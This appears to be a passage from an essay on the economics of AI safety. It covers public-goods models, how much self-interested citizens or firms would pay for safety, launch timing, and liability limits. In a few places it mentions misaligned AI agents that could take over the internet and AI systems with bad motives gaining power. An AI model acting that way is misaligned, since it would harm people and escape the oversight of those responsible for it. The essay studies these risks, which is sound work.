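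### How quickly the returns fall

The country in the table comes fairly close to the ideal because the formula is based on the optimistic assumption that each $10 billion cuts the risk sharply. Little risk soon remains, so payers of very different sizes stop at around the same amount. The world has nearly 24 times as many people as the country but should spend only about 30 percent more.

The result changes a great deal if progress gets harder more gradually, so that the chance of catastrophe is p₀k/(k + X), with the same starting risk and k. The first $10 billion halves the risk, the next halving takes $20 billion, and the one after that $40 billion. A single person still pays nothing. The country would spend about $1.8 trillion and the world should spend about $8.9 trillion, so national self-interest covers only a fifth of the ideal amount instead of three quarters.

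Nobody knows which curve is closer to the truth for AI. The first is more realistic if alignment is an engineering problem that a large enough project could finish, and the second is more realistic if every fix tends to uncover a harder problem. How far someone trusts a large country's self-interest should therefore depend partly on this technical question.

The shortfall also depends on who pays. For the donor with $100, it is the full amount on either curve, and for a world government it would be zero.

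### Three kinds of wall

In the figures so far, safety is a sum to which anyone can add. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that efforts can combine in other ways, and Varian illustrates the possibilities with a city defending itself. If the strength of the city's wall depends on the total work of its builders, their efforts combine as a *sum*. If the wall varies in height and the enemy comes in at the lowest point, the *weakest link* decides the outcome. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, the outcome depends on the *best shot*.

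When protection depends on the builders' total effort, selfish builders leave all the work to whoever has the most to gain relative to his costs. The same happens when protection depends only on the highest wall (the "best shot" case), since a second-highest wall is useless. In both cases, that builder ignores the wall's value to everyone else and builds too little.

Self-interest works much better when safety depends on the weakest link. A builder who neglects his own stretch of the wall can't rely on his neighbour's, because the enemy will come through the gap. To raise the lowest point by a metre, every builder has to add a metre, which makes them all safer. If the builders are identical, they share the cost and the benefit equally, so the height that is best for one of them is also best for the city. Varian shows that this holds for any number of them.

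However, nobody gains by building higher than the lowest stretch. If the others have built nothing, the best selfish choice is to build nothing too. Every height from zero up to the ideal height is therefore an equilibrium, and the builders face a larger version of the stag hunt. If the builders differ, the one with the least to gain relative to his costs limits how high everyone builds.

The order in which people act can also matter. In the weakest-link case, if the others can see what the first builder does, that builder can build to the height they would all accept, knowing that they will match it. When protection depends on everyone's total effort, going first can make things worse, because the first builder may deliberately do nothing so that somebody else has to do the work.

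Some evidence suggests that people respond to these differences. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, ran experiments in which players contributed in turn. The results strongly supported the prediction that people free ride least with the weakest link and most with the best shot. They also note that people generally free ride far less than the standard theory predicts. So the zero in the table's first row shows what self-interest alone would lead people to do, and it is too low for real people, some of whom do give money to safety research.

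### Research that anyone can use

Alignment research, the search for ways to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, is partly a sum, because many small findings add up, and partly a best shot, because one great discovery could serve everyone. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Oxford, suggests that advances in formal verification could be best shots. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what it should, and once one team found a way to do this for AI, others could adopt it.

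Self-interest is enough to fund a project like this if a single payer would gain more than the project's whole cost. A large state plausibly would, but a company that counted only the lives of its 5,000 employees would not, since on the table's assumptions the first dollar it spent would be worth 50 cents to those employees. Companies do have commercial reasons to make their products reliable, but these lead them to favour research they can profit from.

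*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains why exploratory safety research is especially likely to be underfunded. The research also benefits people who didn't pay for it, and its costs are fixed and upfront, so half the money needed for a breakthrough wouldn't produce half the benefit. A company could try to keep its results secret, which would give it more reason to do the research but leave its rivals' systems as dangerous as before.

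Using a shared discovery can also be costly. Safety researchers call the extra cost of building a system safely the *safety tax*. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares alignment techniques by how they could fail. Several techniques with a low safety tax, including training on human feedback, share almost all of their weaknesses, so combining them adds less protection than it seems to. The techniques with the fewest weaknesses have a high safety tax, and leading companies will probably not adopt them for fear of falling behind.

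Something similar has already happened with more ordinary problems. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent AI incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them. Market incentives still weren't enough to prevent them. More research would not have helped much, because people hadn't used what they already knew.

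Companies may even give up part of a safety improvement to go faster, just as drivers with better brakes may drive less cautiously. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of competing AI laboratories in which the labs raise the share of their resources that goes into research from 50 to 61 percent when safety work becomes more effective. The risk of catastrophe still falls, but by less than if they had kept their old pace.

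### Restraint that everyone has to share

Holding back a dangerous system is closer to a weakest-link problem. If nine developers wait and the tenth releases a system that kills everyone, the nine have gained only a little time by waiting.

Varian's result is therefore the best case for the claim that self-interest and the collective interest coincide. In a world of ten equal countries of 800 million people each, where only the least careful country determines the risk, the table's figures imply that each country would be willing to spend about $113 billion on care if the others did the same. A world government would choose the same amount for each country. No country would have to be generous, but each would have to trust the others to spend as much.

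But in Varian's city, the people who build the wall are also the people it protects. The ten countries have the same advantage because together they count every life on Earth. Ten AI companies lack it because they decide how careful to be while 8 billion people stand to die, and a selfish company compares the cost of delay only with its own losses. All ten could trust each other completely and settle on the same low level of care, and none would want to be more careful, even though people outside the companies would want them to be.

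Developers also differ in how much they would gain from a release and in how dangerous they think it is. The boldest developer sets the level of risk for everyone, and adding developers makes it more likely that at least one is reckless. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of being reckless, the chance of at least one reckless developer is 14 percent among three and 64 percent among twenty. Varian similarly finds that adding contributors with varying costs makes a system more reliable if their efforts add up, but less reliable if it depends on the weakest contributor.

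Each careless release may add its own chance of disaster, instead of the least careful developer setting the risk for everyone. The developers are then closer to the harmony game, and each has a selfish reason to take some care even if its rivals are reckless. But like Ada, each would take less care than is best for everyone.

Self-interest is enough to produce restraint only if the decision-makers together bear nearly all of the harm, have similar stakes and costs, expect one another to hold back, and are not competing for a prize. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, competition for the prize accounts for about 92 percent of the gap between the risk that racing labs run and the risk that would be best for all of them. The rest comes from the free-rider problem, in which each lab neglects the harm to the others. That problem would exist without any rivalry, but it may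 be the lesser one for companies in a race.

### AI safety as a global public good

International bodies and groups of scientists increasingly call AI safety a global public good. Blomquist and colleagues examined where this label is accurate and where it could mislead. They think it explains well why markets supply too little safety. The label therefore supports public spending and international coordination, and it draws attention to institutions that already handle similar problems in health and climate.

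They also apply Olson's idea of a privileged group to states. A great power might set and enforce safety standards mainly for its own sake and protect other countries in the process. This is the optimistic reading of the third row of the table. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately may also provoke each other into racing, which would undo some of the benefit.

Calling AI safety a public good can make it seem like everyone's responsibility, even though a few companies and countries build the most advanced systems and there is a straightforward moral argument that they should make those systems safe. In climate policy, poorer countries objected to carrying the same burden as the countries that had caused most of the problem. They may also fear that AI safety rules will slow their development while others keep the benefits.

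Calling safety a public good also makes it sound easier to share than it is. Better tools for seeing what goes on inside a model could help people supervise it, but could also help them build a more powerful and riskier one. Blomquist and colleagues think that some work, such as testing procedures, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms, is easier to separate from advances in capability. Countries could share that work with less worry. Other parts of safety, such as researchers' time and computing power, aren't public goods because using them for one project makes them unavailable for another.

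A company also has less reason to pay for safety research if everyone expects it to give away the results, so calling that research a public good could reduce how much of it the public gets. Contracts under which nobody pays unless enough others do might help with shared costs, but they wouldn't settle who should own the results.

Blomquist and colleagues prefer to match the remedy to each part of the problem rather than treat AI safety as a single problem. It is a waste of time to negotiate a treaty for a precaution that one company can take effectively by itself, or to press individual companies when nothing works until all countries join. They also note that safety rules for aviation and nuclear power started as domestic rules and became international later. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979, for example, led to domestic reforms in the United States before it contributed to international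 standards, but an accident from which nobody recovered would leave no time for such gradual change.

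## How much safety self-interest would pay for

Suppose a government ends free riding by taxing everyone, and its citizens care only about themselves, not about foreigners or future generations. They want the government to buy exactly as much AI safety as is worth the money to them. The argument's third premise depends on whether that amount would be enough. Some economists think such citizens would want to spend a great deal. But the citizens would also want the cures and wealth that advanced AI might bring, and some would be too old or ill to wait long for them.

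### What people would pay to avoid a 1 percent risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones compares the risk from AI with Covid-19. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent, and the United States lost nearly 4 percent of its GDP as people cut back on economic activity to avoid it. Many experts think the risk of death from AI over the next decade or two is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might make sense. Jones doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount. He and two colleagues had earlier calculated that Americans would have been willing to give up 28 percent of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44 percent.

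The comparison with Covid overstates how much people would spend on AI safety out of self-interest, though. Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, points out that people who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and that governments that paid for vaccines could give them to their own citizens first. Nobody can keep the benefits of preventing extinction for themselves in this way.

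Jones's main argument doesn't depend on the pandemic. American agencies value a life at $10 million, the
figure used in the last section, so by their standard avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000. That is more than the country's GDP per person, which is about $85,000. It would be a lot to pay in one year, but people would be protecting all the decades they have left, and they could spread the payments over twenty years at roughly 5 percent of GDP a year.

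The $100,000 is what a person would pay if her payment removed the whole risk, but no one person's payment could do that. Jones's model has a *representative agent*, an imaginary average person whose choice everyone else copies. If she puts 1 percent of her income into safety, 340 million Americans do the same, and she gets the safety that all of their money buys. A real American who paid her share alone would get almost nothing for it, as the last section explained. Jones's figures are therefore what a selfish population should pay jointly. Chevalier notes that Jones doesn't say who would do the spending, and she suggests reading his figures as what a national government could spend on its citizens' behalf.

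### How much safety the money buys

People would pay $100,000 to remove a 1 percent risk, but money may not be able to remove it. In Jones's model some of the risk stays however much people spend, and the rest shrinks as spending grows:

R = R₀[(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^Y]

R₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and Y is total spending, measured in years of GDP. If the country spent one year's GDP on safety, it would remove a fraction ξ of the removable risk. In the baseline case, R₀ is 1 percent and φ and ξ are both one half, so spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

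The representative agent spends until another dollar of safety is worth no more to her than another dollar of consumption. Jones writes this condition as a product of three numbers:

share spent ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones cautiously guesses that it is 0.01. The risk is 1 percent, and the value of life is $10 million, or about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying 0.01, 1 percent and 180 gives 1.8 percent.

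The full model gives much higher figures. In the baseline case, with the danger ten years away, people should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year until then, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. If the starting risk is only half as large, or a life is worth only $5 million, they should spend 8.3 percent. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, they should spend 5.9 percent. The best amount can also fall when spending is more effective. If a year's GDP removes 80 percent of the removable risk instead of 50, the best amount is 12.5 percent, because most of the removable risk is eliminated sooner.

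Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random values, including starting risks from zero to 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent (more than $310 billion a year for the US) in about two thirds of the simulations. In the other third it was zero, usually because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said he couldn't give the exact number but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

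The high figures are hard to reconcile with the $100,000 that Jones starts from. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American. It would lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is worth $10 million. No selfish person would make that trade. The equations in the March 2025 version seem to include the safety gained from ten years of spending but the cost of only one year.

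If people pay for all ten years, the first dollar spent on a 1 percent risk buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the optimal spending in the model is zero. The 15.8 percent of GDP becomes optimal for a 10 percent risk, and about 8 percent is optimal for a 5 percent risk. Those risks match estimates in a survey Jones cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers. Their median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, though the survey didn't limit the danger to the coming decade.

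A rougher test does not need the model. Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years costs each American about $8,500. At a value of $10 million per life, that is worth paying if it lowers the risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,200. The spending would have to remove about a twelfth of a 1 percent risk, or about a sixtieth of a 5 percent risk. In Jones's baseline case it would remove about a thirtieth, which is enough to justify the cost if the risk is 5 percent but not if it is 1 percent.

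So a selfish population has good reason to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year if it thinks the risk is several percent, or if it thinks the spending would reduce the risk more than Jones's baseline assumes. It is quite plausible that the first few billion would do so, since they could go to the most promising research, but much less plausible that the last few trillion would.

### The ordinary case for preventing catastrophes

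In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach a similar conclusion without modeling the whole economy. They ask whether measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would pass the cost-benefit test that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, they calculate that the three dangers together have about a 1.85 percent chance of causing one in the next decade. This gives an average American about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

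Shulman and Thornley's list of measures would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, or about $1,200 per American. They suppose that the measures lower the chance of a catastrophe by only 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the low end of the official range, and discount the benefit heavily because it comes later than the cost. The lives are still worth $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive, so the measures are worth their cost even to people who don't care about the next generation. Under assumptions that they find more realistic, the benefits are over twenty times the costs.

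Shulman and Thornley expect each dollar to reduce the risk of death more than ten times as much as it does in Jones's baseline case. They admit that they can't fully defend the 0.1 points in a single chapter. Most of the money would go to reducing the risk of pandemics, where people know better what to buy, and at most $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. On the same cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would be worth its cost to living Americans if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by only 1 in 50,000.

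Shulman and Thornley write that even entirely self-interested Americans have "reason to hope" that their government does more. Several governments acting together could justify spending still more. By Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worth buying for a group of countries that shared the bill.

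People also care about others, and even a little concern changes the result. The part of foreign aid that saves lives gives a rough measure of this concern, because it shows how much a country will spend to save strangers abroad. Preventing extinction would save about 8 billion people. If citizens care about all of them only as much as aid budgets suggest, the right amount of AI safety spending roughly doubles, from Jones's cautious estimate of 1.8 percent of GDP to about 4 percent. The doubling is more reliable than either figure. People probably care about each other more than aid budgets indicate, so the true increase may be larger. Concern for future people has a similar effect. In Jones's model, counting just one future generation the size of the present one raises the baseline figure from 15.8 to 29.5 percent.

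Chevalier looked at government spending on asteroid defence, which resembles AI safety in that a large enough asteroid could kill everyone and one country's defences protect the rest. By her generous estimate, the United States spent $3 billion to halve the risk. This implies that it valued an American life at around $0.75 million, a tenth of the figure Jones would use over the same ten years. Voters weren't opposed to asteroid defence, since only 9 percent of American adults in a 2023 survey she cites thought NASA should leave asteroids alone. Her calculation is rough, but it suggests that even a government, with its power to tax, may buy much less safety than its citizens' lives would justify.

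### Selfish reasons to hurry

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI is coming anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he asks whether people should want it at all. If AI would raise economic growth to 10 percent a year but had a one-off chance of killing everyone, the largest risk that selfish people should accept would depend on how much they would enjoy being richer.

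People who value every doubling of income equally (log utility) should accept a risk of dying of up to 33 percent. For most people, the value of extra money probably fades faster than that, since someone who already lives well gains little from a fourth television and loses a lot by dying. The acceptable risk then drops to 2 percent or less. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) get a limit of only 0.28 percent for a planner with moderate risk aversion, even though they assume that AI raises growth to 30 percent a year.

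If AI would also cut death rates in half through better medicine, Jones finds that even very cautious people should accept a much higher risk from AI, about 25 percent. This is because a selfish person cares only about her total risk of death, whether from cancer or from an AI system.

These limits assume a choice between taking the gamble and doing without AI. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by letting people pause to work on safety first and letting the economy grow without AI in the meantime. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk.

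The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the situation to heart surgery. The operation may kill the patient, but the disease will certainly do so if he never has it. Bostrom supposes that people now have about 40 years left on average. If AI gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, they would have about 1,400. Launching such a system at once, rather than never, would then lengthen the average life as long as the risk of universal death was below 97 percent:

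(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

The 97 percent limit is based on averages, and hardly anyone would accept a risk that high. Bostrom observes that few people would flip a coin that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. The limit also depends on spectacular medical progress. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

The more practical question is how long to wait. A patient can put off surgery until a better surgeon is available, but he may die first. Bostrom assumes that safety research steadily lowers the risk from AI while people go on dying of other causes. The delay that gives a person the longest life on average is

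t = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or no delay at all if this is negative. Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ is the person's yearly death rate now, and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch. In effect, a person should wait as long as another month of safety work lowers the risk from AI by more than his own chance of dying that month.

### Maya and Walter

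The formula gives different answers for different people. Maya is 33 and has a 2 percent chance of dying each year, so she can expect about 50 more years. Walter is 79 and has a 10 percent chance, so he can expect 9 to 10. Real death rates rise with age, but fixed rates keep the arithmetic simple. Both would live for centuries after a successful launch and die in a failed one. The risk of failure is 20 percent today and halves every year.

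| Delay in years | Risk from AI | Maya's chance of surviving the wait and the launch | Walter's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 10% | 88% | 81% |
| 2 | 5% | 91% | 77% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 92% | 71% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 91% | 65% |

By Bostrom's formula, Maya should want to wait 2.9 years and Walter about 7 months. The risk from AI is still 13 percent at Walter's date and under 3 percent at Maya's. They agree about the facts, and neither is reckless. Waiting until Maya's date would lower Walter's chance of survival by about ten percentage points.

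Walter and Maya both want some delay, so they agree in direction but not in amount. Even that agreement would disappear if the risk today were 10 percent instead of 20. Walter would then want to launch immediately, while Maya would still want to wait nearly two years.

Bostrom also expects the sick, the poor and the miserable to favour an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain. He adds that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should therefore launch sooner than the average person would like. Concern for family may not settle when to launch, since Walter might want to wait for his granddaughter's sake while she might want to hurry for his.

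The best time to launch depends as much on the speed of safety research as on a person's age. If the risk fell by only 5 percent a year, even Maya would do best to launch at once, since she would be more likely to die waiting than to benefit from the improvement. Very fast progress also shortens the best delay, because the danger is soon gone. In most of Bostrom's cases, the best delay is a few years at most. He thinks a pause would be most useful after a powerful system exists but before anyone releases it, because researchers could then study the actual system. He also warns that a badly designed pause could make things worse, and he doesn't recommend any particular policy.

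The mathematician Olle Häggström was 58 when he wrote *Full speed ahead*, well past the age at which Bostrom's argument should begin to appeal to him. But he calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances, and worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he turns 65.

### Whose future counts

People who want a long delay usually care about more than their own survival. A common argument is that extinction would destroy an enormous future, so even a slightly lower chance of it is worth decades without new cures. Anyone who cares only about people now alive will reject this. Others reject it because AI systems that replaced humanity might build a civilization of their own, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would end civilization. The whole value of the future would be lost only if the AI civilization were worth much less than ours, and advocates of delay seldom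 argue for that in detail.

One reply is that nobody has shown it would be worth as much, and that most people want their own descendants to inherit the world. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a commenter objects that Bostrom's calculation ignores that ordinary people care about their children and about the world carrying on. Bostrom answers that he wouldn't call his viewpoint the correct one, only part of a more plausible view.

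The dispute doesn't matter to a selfish person, because she would be dead whoever came after her. Her choice depends on how likely she is to die and what she gains by hurrying. She will probably want to wait if she thinks extinction is more likely than not, and may want to go ahead if she thinks it is unlikely. But Maya's case shows that even an unlikely disaster can justify a delay, provided safety research is progressing quickly.

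But her delay may be much shorter than would be best for everyone, if we count people not yet born. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even a very long delay could be worthwhile for them if it made extinction less likely. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, similarly finds that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. He concludes that spreading safety techniques could sometimes increase the danger, presumably because a selfish developer is willing to release a system once it is somewhat safer.

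Selfish people should therefore be more willing to spend money on safety than to wait for it. If better-funded researchers could cut the risk by three quarters each year instead of half, Maya's best chance of survival would rise from 92 to 95 percent and Walter's from 81 to 86 percent. Both could launch within two years. Walter has at least as much reason as Maya to want that research, though much less reason to want a pause.

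Money and time are hard to separate. Danial Lashkari, discussing Jones's paper, observes that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops. Examining a finished system's goals takes weeks or months however many people a company hires, and Walter has a nearly 1 percent chance of dying during each month of waiting.

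## Whether AI companies bear enough of the risk they create

In the last section, selfish citizens decide together how much to invest in safety. In practice, a few executives and investors decide how long a company examines a system before releasing it. A catastrophe would kill them too, but they stand to gain much more than the average person if things go well. They may therefore want to take risks that most people would refuse.

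### What developers count

According to *What if we just didn't build AGI*, everyone might privately agree that racing ahead is madness, yet nobody wants to be the one who urges caution. In an online discussion of the essay in May 2025, Matthew Barnett denied that AI developers are in this position. He argued that, unlike a polluting factory owner, they can't leave the harm to other people, because AI companies hold billions of dollars in equity that would be worthless after a catastrophe. He added that the main benefits, higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would reach nearly everyone, whichever company came first.

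Barnett concluded that each company's private calculation already includes much of what matters to society, and that if companies seem to be racing, they do so because they disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much growth is worth. He based this on Charles Jones's model of the choice between growth and extinction risk. But that model has only one decision-maker, so it can't show whether several rivals would choose the same pace.

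A company doesn't have to bear all of the harm from a release to make the right choice about it, as long as most of the benefit also goes to other people. If it got a fiftieth of the benefit and bore a fiftieth of the harm, it would go ahead exactly when the total benefit exceeded the total harm. It takes too much risk only if its share of the benefit is larger than its share of the harm.

Suppose a successful AI release would be worth $5 trillion to the world, of which the company would keep $100 billion. Suppose also that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people and wipe out the company's $1 trillion value. If the company cared only about its owners' wealth, it would accept a risk of catastrophe of up to about 9 percent. At $10 million per life, the deaths would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, so the world should accept a risk of at most about 1 in 16,000. The company would accept more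 risk because it would receive a fiftieth of the benefit, while its own loss would be only 1/80,000 of the world's.

The comparison changes if the release would also save lives. Jones found a 25 percent risk acceptable if AI halved death rates, which is well above this company's 9 percent, so even very cautious people would want the company to take more risk than its owners' wealth alone would lead it to take. A company's small share of the harm therefore doesn't prove that it will go too fast. But Barnett's conclusion holds only if the benefits are enormous and a short delay would sacrifice a good part of them.

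The chief executive could also lose his own life, a loss the company's accounts don't include. If he wanted only money and a long life, he might be quite careful.

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the cost-benefit study of catastrophes discussed earlier, replied to Barnett that such people want other things. Some of them, like Elon Musk, fear what a rival with different ideals would do with very powerful AI. Musk helped found OpenAI largely because he didn't trust Google's leaders with it. Companies also fear for their survival. A company whose models are a few months behind may lose money on every sale while its competitors earn margins of 50 percent.

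Shulman's main point is that a developer doesn't count the whole risk to the world, only the amount that it adds to the risk from its rivals. Suppose a chief executive values staying alive at 100 and leading the field at another 30. If he skips a month of tests, his chance of leading rises from 20 to 30 percent, but there is a 1 percent chance that his system kills everyone. As long as no rival's system does so first, he can expect

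100 + 0.2 × 30 = 106

if he runs the tests, and

0.99 × (100 + 0.3 × 30) = 107.9

if he skips them, so he skips them. If the dangers are independent, the risk from his rivals shrinks both results by the same proportion and makes no difference to his choice. He would skip the tests if his rivals had a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, and he would also skip them if they had a 50 percent chance.

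If five companies each take four such shortcuts, together they create an 18 percent risk of extinction. If they have all sped up equally, each still has a 20 percent chance of leading, so the added risk has gained none of them an advantage. Shulman thinks that companies could reach very high levels of risk through small steps like these. Each company is also inclined to think its rivals are the reckless ones, which makes this worse.

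Barnett answered that Musk is unusual. He thought the heads of Google and Microsoft were more like conventional executives, who want profits and market share. He granted that competition speeds up AI progress, but he doubted that the best pace for society is much slower than the present one. Some policies also slow AI down too much, for a reason similar to the one that leads companies to speed it up. For example, a politician who restricts chip exports gets the credit while everyone shares the cost.

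Shulman and Barnett therefore agree on which way competition pushes companies but disagree on how far. Shulman thought that leaders who believed they were close to building AI would want a year or two for safety testing if they had no competitors. He didn't claim that companies secretly want to ban AI for good. Barnett is probably right that most executives are conventional, but this doesn't help his case much, since a conventional company weighs $100 billion of profit against its own $1 trillion and leaves out everybody else.

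### Knowing the danger and going ahead

If Barnett is right that the disagreement is about facts, people who agree that a system is dangerous should mostly refuse to use it. Katja Grace gave reasons to doubt that they would three years earlier, in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022).

In one example, a woman needs a lawyer. An AI system would cost her $100 and a human lawyer $10,000. She believes that such systems have bad motives and that humanity is slowly losing power as people hand resources over to them. She cares about this, but her own case would add very little to the problem, and she isn't willing to spend an extra $9,900 to avoid that.

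In another example, a man has to decide whether to deploy the largest AI model yet or call off the project. He thinks models will become a threat to humanity at some size, but he doesn't know which, and he puts the chance that this model is large enough at 1 percent. He values the future of humanity a lot, though not ten times as much as his career. To him, a 1 percent chance of losing humanity's future is therefore not as bad as losing a tenth of his career. Calling off the project would damage his career more than that, so he deploys the model.

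Both of these people are right about the danger, and both care about humanity. A selfish man in the second example would think only of his own 1 percent chance of dying. Avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 by the official standard, less than many AI researchers earn in a year. Rich people would pay more to avoid it, but even $1 million is small compared with the value of a founder's shares.

The delay between a decision and its harm makes the problem worse. Grace points out that the catastrophe may come decades after the decisions that cause it, whereas the client saves her money today. A 60-year-old chief executive may not expect to be alive by then. People who believe that others will use the dangerous systems anyway have even less reason to hold back, because they think their restraint would change nothing.

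Grace's examples don't show that a selfish person should always go ahead. If the man thought his model had a 30 percent chance of killing everyone, including himself, his career would be a poor reason to deploy it. But a developer may never face that choice, only a long series of models, each a little larger than the last and each probably safe.

### What a company can lose

The law could make up for some of this by making a company pay for the harm it does to others, as a court could have done with Ada, but a company can't pay more than it has.

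*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the kind of accident that might lead to such a claim. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet, which might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Suppose a company worth $20 billion has a 2 percent chance of causing an accident that would do $500 billion in damage. It could halve that chance for $1 billion. The precaution would prevent $5 billion in damage on average, so it is worth the money, and a company that expected to pay the full damages would buy it. But this company can lose only $20 billion, so the precaution saves it about $200 million on average. It does better to keep its $1 billion and risk bankruptcy.

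The result would be the same if the accident did $5 trillion in damage. Once the damage exceeds the company's value, other people bear any further harm, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the company no reason to prevent it. The company in the example would buy the precaution out of self-interest only if it were worth at least about $100 billion. Its shareholders would lose their shares if it went bankrupt, but creditors generally could not take their other property.

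Liability therefore works best on the richest companies and worst on those like Shulman's laggard, which is losing money on every sale. Such a company has little for a court to take, and a risky release may be its only chance of survival. Compulsory insurance might help, because an insurer would have to be able to pay for the harm and would charge the company for the risk in advance.

After a catastrophe that killed everyone, no one could sue. The fear of lawsuits might still make such a catastrophe less likely if the precautions that prevent ordinary accidents also prevent the worst ones. Otherwise, an AI company has only its own future to lose. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make this assumption in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model of two rival firms, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits and has no other effect on them. The prospect of losing those profits can be enough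 to make both firms hold back if the danger is great, but Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the losses to society.

### What customers will pay for

Accidents are bad for business, so companies have a reason to invest in safety even without legal liability. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes how much safety profit-seeking would produce. Tsoy assumes that one provider sells access to a language model, and several competing firms build it into their products. The firms might be travel agencies that use it to run their chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the provider's doesn't, and the provider isn't liable.

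The provider first decides how much safety training to give its model. Each agency then bargains with the provider over a fee, adds its own safety training, and competes with the other agencies for customers. The provider's training makes every agency's chatbot safer, whereas an agency's own training helps only that agency.

The agencies spend more on safety than would be best for the profits of the industry as a whole. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from the others. Its gain is partly their loss, and it doesn't count their loss. From Tsoy's formulas, as long as the agencies do some of the training themselves, the total level of safety training that they choose is larger than the most profitable level for the industry by a factor of

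[(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)]^(1/(1 + β))

Here m is the number of agencies, γ (from 0 to 1) measures how similar their products are, and β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as training increases. With m = 5, γ = 0.5 and β = 1, the agencies exceed the most profitable level by 53 percent.

This is too much only from the industry's point of view. Customers also gain when costs fall, and if their gain counts too, the same five agencies do about 3 percent too little. If their products were more alike, with a γ of 0.8, they would do about 9 percent too much. Neither figure includes the harm accidents do directly to customers, so the best level for customers is probably higher.

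The provider, on the other hand, may well do too little safety training. The training is worth something to every agency, but the provider has to recover the cost through fees negotiated after it has spent the money, and bargaining gives it only part of what the training is worth. Suppose it gets half of the gain and charges a flat subscription, and that making the model twice as well trained for the agencies' purposes takes four times as much training. It will then do only a quarter as much as would be best for the industry. Together, the agencies would gladly pay for more, but each negotiates its own fee separately.

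Tsoy considers only smaller errors, the kind that more training data can reduce, and not catastrophes. But the provider in his model, which is the party that resembles OpenAI or Anthropic, earns money only from safety that its customers value. A travel agency will pay extra for a chatbot that gets the cancellation terms right, but it has hardly any more reason than the donor with $100 to pay extra for one that is slightly less likely to help end civilization.

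A reputation for safety may also help a company hire good people. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company's success, so he isn't a neutral source. The effect is also limited to practices that job candidates hear about, which may not be the ones that matter most.

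### Whether companies want everyone to slow down

Barnett suggested testing his view by looking at companies' lobbying. If companies wanted everyone to slow down but felt unable to do so alone, they would lobby for limits on the whole industry and go as fast as they could in the meantime. As far as he knew, no company was lobbying for slower progress internationally, which he took as a sign that they might not want it.

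In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow down automated AI research. The statement says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself. Shulman had made a similar point, though the signatories were employees and not the people in charge.

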